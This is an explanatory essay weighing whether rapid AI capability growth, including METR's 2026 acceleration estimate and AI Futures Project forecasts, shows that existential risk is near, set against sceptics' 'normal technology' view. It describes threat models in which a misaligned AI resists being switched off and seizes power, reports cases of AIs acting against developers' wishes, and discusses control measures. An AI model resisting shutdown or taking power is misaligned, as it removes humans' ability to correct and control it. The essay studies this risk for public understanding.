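# Does the speed of AI progress show how near existential risk is?

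## What is growing, what is feared, and what "imminent" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly for several years, and in 2026 that improvement seems to have sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was by then improving its models about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR treats this figure as rough. Its staff would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

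Some people take figures like this as a warning that AI could soon drive humanity extinct or permanently end human control over the future. Others accept the figures but deny that they show this. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "progress", "risk" and "imminent" each have several meanings.

### Existential risk and present-day harm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe slightly more carefully, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take from there. Permanence matters more than the death toll. A war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not qualify if the survivors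 rebuilt.

A catastrophe could also be existential with few deaths or none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from two other endpoints, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and permanent disempowerment, in which people may go on living, even comfortably, but lose any real influence over where civilisation is heading. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, if institutions handed decisions to AI a few at a time until there was no realistic way to take them back.

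Suppose a company trains a very capable AI system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Being switched off would defeat those goals, so the system acts to prevent it and ends up with power that nobody can take back. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats this as the more prominent of two routes to extinction in the literature. The other is accident and misuse, for instance when someone uses AI to design a new and highly lethal pathogen.

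"Loss of control" is a looser term. The International AI Safety Report uses it for AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Control might still be regained without a clear path, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the label "strict" for cases from which society could never recover. A headline about loss of control may therefore describe a serious incident that engineers fix within a week.

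Present-day harm is damage that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful decisions, fraud, surveillance or lost work. For example, police may arrest someone because face-recognition software wrongly matched them to a security video. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, holds more than 1,000 events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Investigators can count these events, look for causes and check whether a fix worked. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe this way, because nobody would be in a position to try again. Evidence about the risk has to be indirect, which is one reason people rely so heavily on growth curves.

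### What the curves show

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Something that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, 16-fold in two years and about 1,000-fold in five. If it doubled every four months instead, it would grow about 33,000-fold in five years. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every d months reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. The time it takes to reach a given level, in months, is the number of doublings needed multiplied by d.

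The best-known curve of this kind in AI plots the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner, so the horizon does not measure how long an AI can work alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously in other kinds of work. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

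Even so, the long-run growth is clear. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-2, from early 2019, could manage only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while its GPT-5, from August 2025, could manage tasks of around three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or a little over 12 doublings in 78 months, roughly one every six months. Getting from three hours to a working month of 160 hours takes nearly six more doublings, which would take just under three years at six months each, or just under two years at four months each. Since then, the strongest models have begun to exceed what the test can measure well. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research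 were also getting harder to measure.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Newer models soon max out any single test, but the index can still compare models released years apart. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. To show what those scores mean, Epoch AI translates them back into test results. On a practice version of a hard American high-school mathematics contest, GPT-4 got 1% of the problems right and GPT-5 got 87%. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, built mostly on its own private benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

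Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. If a company uses ten times as much computation and its new methods make each unit go three times as far, effective compute grows 30-fold. Forecasters like the measure because they can estimate how fast it will rise. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much of it an "automated coder" would need, which is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give it up. They then use a model to estimate when companies will have that much.

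### Time until what?

A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach some named milestone. People often leave the name out. "Two years" might mean two years until a company has a remarkable system in its data centre, or two years until everyone is dead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates six milestones in a post from November 2026. For Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a timeline can be the time until:

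1. an AI system with some particular capability exists;
2. AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans effectively out of the loop;
3. AI has some given effect on the physical world;
4. the point of no return, after which human decisions cannot in practice change the outcome;
5. visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge;
6. human extinction.

Most of the dates people cite are for the first milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on two capabilities. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI good enough at AI research that a company would choose it over its whole human research staff. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that an SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody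 deliberately slowed development, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other forecasters predict when superintelligence will arrive, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives a date within a year, but only if the recent acceleration compounds.

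Effects outside the laboratory could come much later. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. It gives only a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than three years. So someone could consistently expect astonishing systems in 2027 and fairly ordinary offices in 2030.

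Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. Christiano is warning that a takeover could happen in that time, not forecasting that it will. Mowshowitz himself thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity passes the point of no return during 2027.

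The milestones may not arrive in the order listed. The point of no return might come before AI has changed daily life very much, and it would almost certainly come before a takeover that everyone could see. People might have no clear sign that it had passed, so anyone who waits for visible trouble before worrying could be too late.

The word "imminent" can also obscure the fact that people may agree about where AI is heading but disagree about how fast it will get there. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes three beliefs that many people in AI safety share: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will be transformed shortly afterwards. He observes that each belief combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. One can accept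 the first claim in each belief and doubt the second.

### From a growth rate to a catastrophe

Getting from "capabilities are growing fast" to "existential risk is near" takes several premises, and the argument needs all of them:

1. The measure that is growing tracks real ability.
2. The trend will continue.
3. It will soon carry AI past a threshold at which systems become dangerous.
4. Systems past that threshold would probably cause an existential catastrophe.
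5. Safeguards good enough to stop them would not be ready.

A growth rate is most relevant to whether the trend will continue and when it will reach the threshold, but it doesn't show where the threshold is. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said they did not know what time horizon would correspond to their automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Forecasters who agree on the growth rate can therefore still disagree by years about when the trend will reach the threshold.

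Growth in a measure also doesn't prove that the measure tracks ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. It compares the ECI to IQ in this respect. A straight line on a chart of such a measure could therefore mean that ability is accelerating or levelling off.

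Whether dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe depends on their goals, the access people give them and the ability of others to intervene, and growth rates are weak evidence about these. In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, for example, the first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. The other five concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of making them safe, whether some would seek power, whether that would end in permanent human disempowerment, and whether such an outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says the main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise lists the claim about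 dates, under "timelines", as one of several preconditions.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem of safeguards as a gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control it. Fast growth in capabilities widens the gap only if control grows more slowly, and neither has an agreed measure. But speed also matters in its own right. Carlsmith argues that when capabilities rise quickly, the world has less time to gain experience with smaller failures and correct them.

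The same evidence can change one belief much more than a related one. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that there would be an intelligence explosion (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). In an intelligence explosion, self-improvement keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Neither update settles whether such a system would be dangerous.

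A simple formula keeps the two kinds of evidence apart:

**Risk by date T = probability that AI reaches the threshold by T × conditional risk**

The conditional risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that AI has reached the threshold. Growth curves mainly affect estimates of the first factor. Because that factor is a probability and cannot exceed one, faster growth can raise the total only as far as the conditional risk, unless the speed itself makes catastrophe more likely in the way Carlsmith describes. The formula ignores any delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. It also leaves out disasters caused by weaker systems, which Sienicki and Sienicki think could be hard to control too if people deployed them widely enough.

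Those who believe the risk is close, including Lifland and colleagues, expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Cal Newport argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling up today's language models will not be nearly enough (*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, 2026). Others put present harms first. Robbins, for example, argues that the end of the world is an obsession of elites and that most people have bigger problems (*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, 2026).

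## The case that fast progress brings existential risk close

People who think existential risk is close usually start from AI research, because AI is learning to do this research, which produces better AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies, then probably we will lose control" within a couple of years. He was correcting Patel, who had introduced him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years.

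Kokotajlo argues that companies are close to automating the whole process of AI research. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that they will do so in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029. Progress would then speed up, probably by a lot, and today's weaknesses, such as how much data a model needs to learn something, would mostly disappear. The resulting systems would outperform top experts at nearly everything, and since nobody would have worked out how to give them the goals their makers intended, they would end up in charge.

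There is fairly direct evidence that AI research and development is being automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research and development AI does. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the change in those figures over 12 months "nothing short of a paradigm shift" (*Crunch time is now more than ever*, 2026). METR's assessment then suggested that the automation was already making Anthropic's models improve faster, and several forecasters changed their predicted dates within days.

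### The forecast of 10 November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. By 10 November, all its forecasters thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues rushed the post out because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

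METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. It also put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario in which humans irreversibly lose control in late 2027 and die out in 2030.

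The factor of 1.7 applies to overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so the speedup in researchers' work has to be far larger, as Cotra explains. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of an SAR in six ways:

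| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | The recent pace of improvement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Exponential growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Share of tasks automated | The trend in Anthropic's published automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the capabilities index (ECI) | The growing gain in research speed that comes with each extra point | July or December 2027 |
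| Tom Davidson's toy model | Self-improvement strong enough to feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Research judgement, which the forecasters call "research taste", is skill at deciding which experiments are worth running. This method doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It assumes that AI doesn't increase the pace any further, and still gives a date of 2027 for an SAR because the recent pace is already well above the historical one. The month is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's settings.

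The uplift method gives the latest date, which could be wrong in either direction. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date later, but Lifland and colleagues see reasons to expect uplift to grow faster than an exponential, which would make it earlier. Extending Anthropic's automation figures also leaves out any further speed-up from automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

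The ECI method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Because the model assumes this singularity, it isn't evidence that one will happen.

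The filtered model gives the earliest date. Lifland and colleagues took their existing simulation, which produces many possible futures from different settings, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In a typical one, AI's research judgement already matches a median researcher's in September, and further automation then increases the pace. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

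Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate estimates would be. Most of them use figures from inside one company, covering about a year, and several depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up or on what staff say about their own productivity. If the true speed-up were near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3 times, several of these dates would move later together.

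### Different dates, similar warnings

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking to Patel (2026) as a private citizen, in *Paul Christiano*, he described a "pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" that AIs would take over or disempower humanity. For the coming year he put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without serious precautions. His estimate for three years is near 50% if companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

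Christiano also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He pointed to METR's finding and to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and he doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice in time.

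Even a company that did notice might find it hard to stop. If it held back a dangerous system, someone could steal it or the methods for building it, and continue the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Christiano therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough. He expects the security fixes to take months, possibly six to 12, and admits that few people share his view.

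Häggström wants humanity to "pull the emergency brakes pretty much immediately", although he isn't certain about 2027. A week later, in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that "nothing is certain" and that there were enough signs of an imminent intelligence explosion to take the possibility very seriously. The case for braking at once rests on how bad the outcome would be and the lack of an adequate safety plan, as well as on the date.

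Others give later dates. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, and Patel's date is 2030. Yet Jurkovic thinks avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive slowing within six to 12 months in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion.

Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027 than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of an SAR that year below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He still thinks the recent moves towards earlier dates are in the right direction, and that people should have made many of them months ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. Small changes in acceleration greatly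 change when things happen, so he wants plans that would work whether or not the crucial events came in 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

These writers give different dates but draw much the same conclusion, that AI may well take over AI research before anyone knows how to control the resulting systems, and that by then it could be too late to start preparing. They can hold this view without thinking 2027 is the most likely year. A one-in-three chance is enough for Christiano, and Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

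### The premises about control

Much of this argument depends not on the growth rate but on how likely AIs are to take over if superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris, whom Häggström quotes at length, also gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year, and thinks that if it arrives the AIs will "probably" take over. If "probably" means more than half, the risk from systems built in the coming year is at least one in six. For a world without a slowdown, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence at a third and the chance of takeover at significantly more than 10%. Assuming that a takeover would require superintelligence, his figures suggest that the risk of takeover given superintelligence is well above 30%. Someone who accepted the same timeline but put that risk at 1% would get a total of about one in 300.

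So the argument depends heavily on why these people think the conditional risk is so high. Shlegeris thinks so because developers don't seem to know how to give AIs human values. As evidence, he cites many cases in the previous six months in which AIs did things they knew their users and developers did not want. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Häggström says the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is to hope that increasingly capable AIs will solve the problem for them.

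The AI Futures Project expects that hope to fail if a SAR arrives soon. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track to align a SAR", and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Companies couldn't trust the system they were counting on to do the safety research. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the SAR's training recipe, and maybe the trained model itself.

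Misbehaviour by current models is good evidence that today's methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about whether a much more capable system would try to take power. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, disagreed with him about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.

People who agree about the speed of AI progress can still differ widely on this premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement, and that letting it do so would be dangerous. But he also believes AI can be built safely, and he opposes a pause. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence,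 even with AI's help. More data on how fast models are improving would not settle that disagreement.

The argument also assumes that an SAR would quickly lead to systems that are superhuman at everything else. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research and contains no evidence on this step. Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. A takeover soon afterwards also requires the new systems to gain real-world power quickly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about existential risk expect highly capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

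### What would change their minds

Christiano's demand is the easiest to meet. He asks the companies to stop improving their algorithms because their security is weak, so better security would remove much of his reason for stopping now. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks the pause should last until both security and alignment are ready.

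Lifland's standard is stricter. He thinks companies should not build existentially dangerous AI until they know with high confidence how to do it safely, which he expects to take many years of slowed development. He therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by an international agreement. He would accept resuming development without that confidence only if negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would want American companies to go as slowly as they could without losing the race.

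Mowshowitz says the alarming forecasts could fail if the estimates of acceleration are wrong, research hits a bottleneck, or the results matter less than people expect. If 2027 ended with neither an SAR nor a deliberate slowdown, that would count against the AI Futures Project's forecast, but it would weaken the argument about control much less. Amodei has suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay an SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait because he thinks the safety work needs years.

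## The case that growth rates say little about when catastrophe could come

The most careful sceptics accept nearly all the evidence that AI is improving fast. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

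People who doubt that catastrophe is near make three different claims, which they often conflate. The first is that progress will slow before AI becomes dangerous. The second is that the growth curves measure the wrong thing. The third is that progress is real and may well continue, but won't lead to catastrophe, or at least not soon. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others. For example, a new mathematical proof by an AI is evidence against the view that models have stopped improving, but it hardly affects the view that hospitals will take a decade to adopt them.

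### Responsible scepticism

Dan Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism", meaning that it faces up to how fast capabilities are rising. A responsible sceptic doesn't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that they will soon stop improving, or assume that the human mind works in a way no machine could copy. Williams grants that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026, and that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also thinks that the people he affectionately calls "the crazy AI people" have forecast capabilities better than many of their critics.

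But he doubts their beliefs that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world are close. Some of them expect a century of technological progress within a decade, although electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Williams's doubts begin with prior odds, meaning how likely a claim looks before anyone examines the specific evidence. Crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than that the largest and fastest transformation in history will start within a few years. If someone gives this claim a 1% chance and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, Bayes' rule moves the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at about 83%. Two people could therefore agree on how strong METR's findings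 are and still disagree widely about what will happen.

It is hard to say how much initial trust to place in forecasts based on growth rates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology changes over time, and less about the technology itself. It describes an early forecast by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a sign of a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His failed prediction is a reason to start with low trust in such forecasts, but only a modest one, because coal output was much weaker evidence about the future of technology than direct tests of AI systems are about the future of AI.

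The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes much further than Williams. She calls it "completely baseless" to claim that AI will probably be smarter than humans by 2030, because nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by the same reasoning, nobody could ever have predicted an invention without already knowing how to make it.

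Williams doesn't think any of the reasons for doubt he knows of is conclusive. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the crazy AI people might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Even the best sceptical arguments, he says, are about speed and scale, not direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. If so, people would have more time, but they would still need to prepare for much the same thing.

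### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, but they think its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades.

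The argument distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption by people and organisations, which happen at different speeds. In legal work, for example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which was an advance in methods. Someone would still have to build a product that prepares legal filings reliably, and law firms would then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, so a high score is weak evidence that either step will happen soon.

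Electricity, for example, did little to raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, because AI can't learn freely by trial and error there. The game-playing program AlphaZero took only a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any human, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars have also improved with practice, since better cars can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that took more than two decades, because developers had to expand testing gradually to keep it safe. In medicine, AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory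 approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By contrast, software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A model might be able to run a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it to the controls. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said power also depends on the environment in which people deploy a system, and "that environment is something that we control". Sienicki and Sienicki agree that nobody can tell how much autonomy or access to resources a model will have just from how general its abilities are.

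Much alignment research tries to ensure that a very powerful AI would behave well, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from becoming that powerful. They suggest giving each system only the access it needs for its task, monitoring what it does, and shutting it off automatically if it crosses a safety threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

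That optimism depends partly on their view that in most fields AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. For instance, they predict that it won't meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI became much better than people at persuasion, it might convince the people who control its access to give it more. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may have strong reasons to give AI real power.

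### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They expected outside limits on AI's power to keep its effects slow even if capabilities kept rising quickly. They gave little space to recursive self-improvement because an AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They also thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but that claim is harder to maintain after METR's report.

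Narayanan has since qualified the view. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, which he summarised in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a substantial concession, because the 2025 guide said the framework would hold even if AI improved itself. He still denied that any milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

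Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will do more than capabilities to set the pace at which society changes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's findings on Anthropic, announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society.

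They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. To measure it, they are testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This test is more realistic than a set of questions with known answers, but the field moves fast and the result could soon be out of date. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

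### The claim that progress will slow

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on progress slowing, but they list several reasons why it might. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Limited computing power and cost could also hold back new methods. The philosopher David Thorstad questions the growth assumptions behind the idea of an intelligence explosion.

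Those who expect danger soon reply that progress has sped up. According to the figures Williams cites, the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. A slowdown might also come too late to matter. By one of the AI Futures Project's methods, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 even if AI doesn't speed up progress any further.

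An older reply comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil treats this as a law that goes back to the beginning of the universe. A weaker claim is enough here, that AI could keep improving after one training method reaches its limits.

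The results of 2026 have weakened this sceptical claim more than the other two. Progress could still slow in 2027, but anyone who predicts a slowdown now has to explain why the recent acceleration won't last.

Erdil's doubt about a software-only singularity is narrower and has held up better. He means something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up. METR's finding makes this more plausible, but a doubling of the pace is still far short of it. Tadepalli's objection that METR's report covers only AI research is also still valid.

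### The claim that the curves measure the wrong thing

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble what professionals do. Sorting legal requests by area of law makes a good benchmark because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing is harder to test because it takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A model could therefore improve very fast on benchmarks and much more slowly at the work that would change the profession. The writer Ramez Naam has examined the same problem by comparing benchmarks with company data.

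*Lab vs. Life* reports one reply, that skills may carry over. An AI that became superhuman at coding might have learned to plan and manage long projects in general, and so could pick up other work without much real-world practice. A second reply follows from the argument about self-improvement. If the danger starts with AI that can do AI research, it doesn't matter much whether that AI can practise law yet. Kokotajlo expects its other weaknesses to disappear soon afterwards.

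The results of 2026 have weakened part of this claim, because it is no longer plausible that AI is good only at exams. Security flaws in widely used software are real problems, and nobody already had the answer to the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer or an expert can check the answer in both cases, so they fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. METR's headline estimate has a similar limit, because it concerns improvement on benchmarks. The most important question now is how much of AI research is easy to check. It is often easy to check the work of running an experiment and measuring the result, but not the choice of which questions are worth years of work.

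### The claim that progress won't soon lead to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect rapid progress in the lab, so such progress is poor evidence against this claim. Adoption is a better test. In November 2026, a technology newsletter writer told a historians' conference that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*).

The figures can support either side. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, yet the review found no effect on the economy as a whole. Organisations may be slow to make use of AI, or this may be the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity stays flat or dips while firms reorganise and then rises. Narayanan and Kapoor add that counting users exaggerates adoption, since trying a free chatbot is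 a much smaller step than buying a computer or changing how you work.

People who expect rapid change reply that more capable AI could remove the obstacles itself by adapting to each organisation, learning on the job and solving the problems that delay its deployment. That is possible, but regulators and courts would still take time, and clinical trials would still have to wait for patients to recover or relapse.

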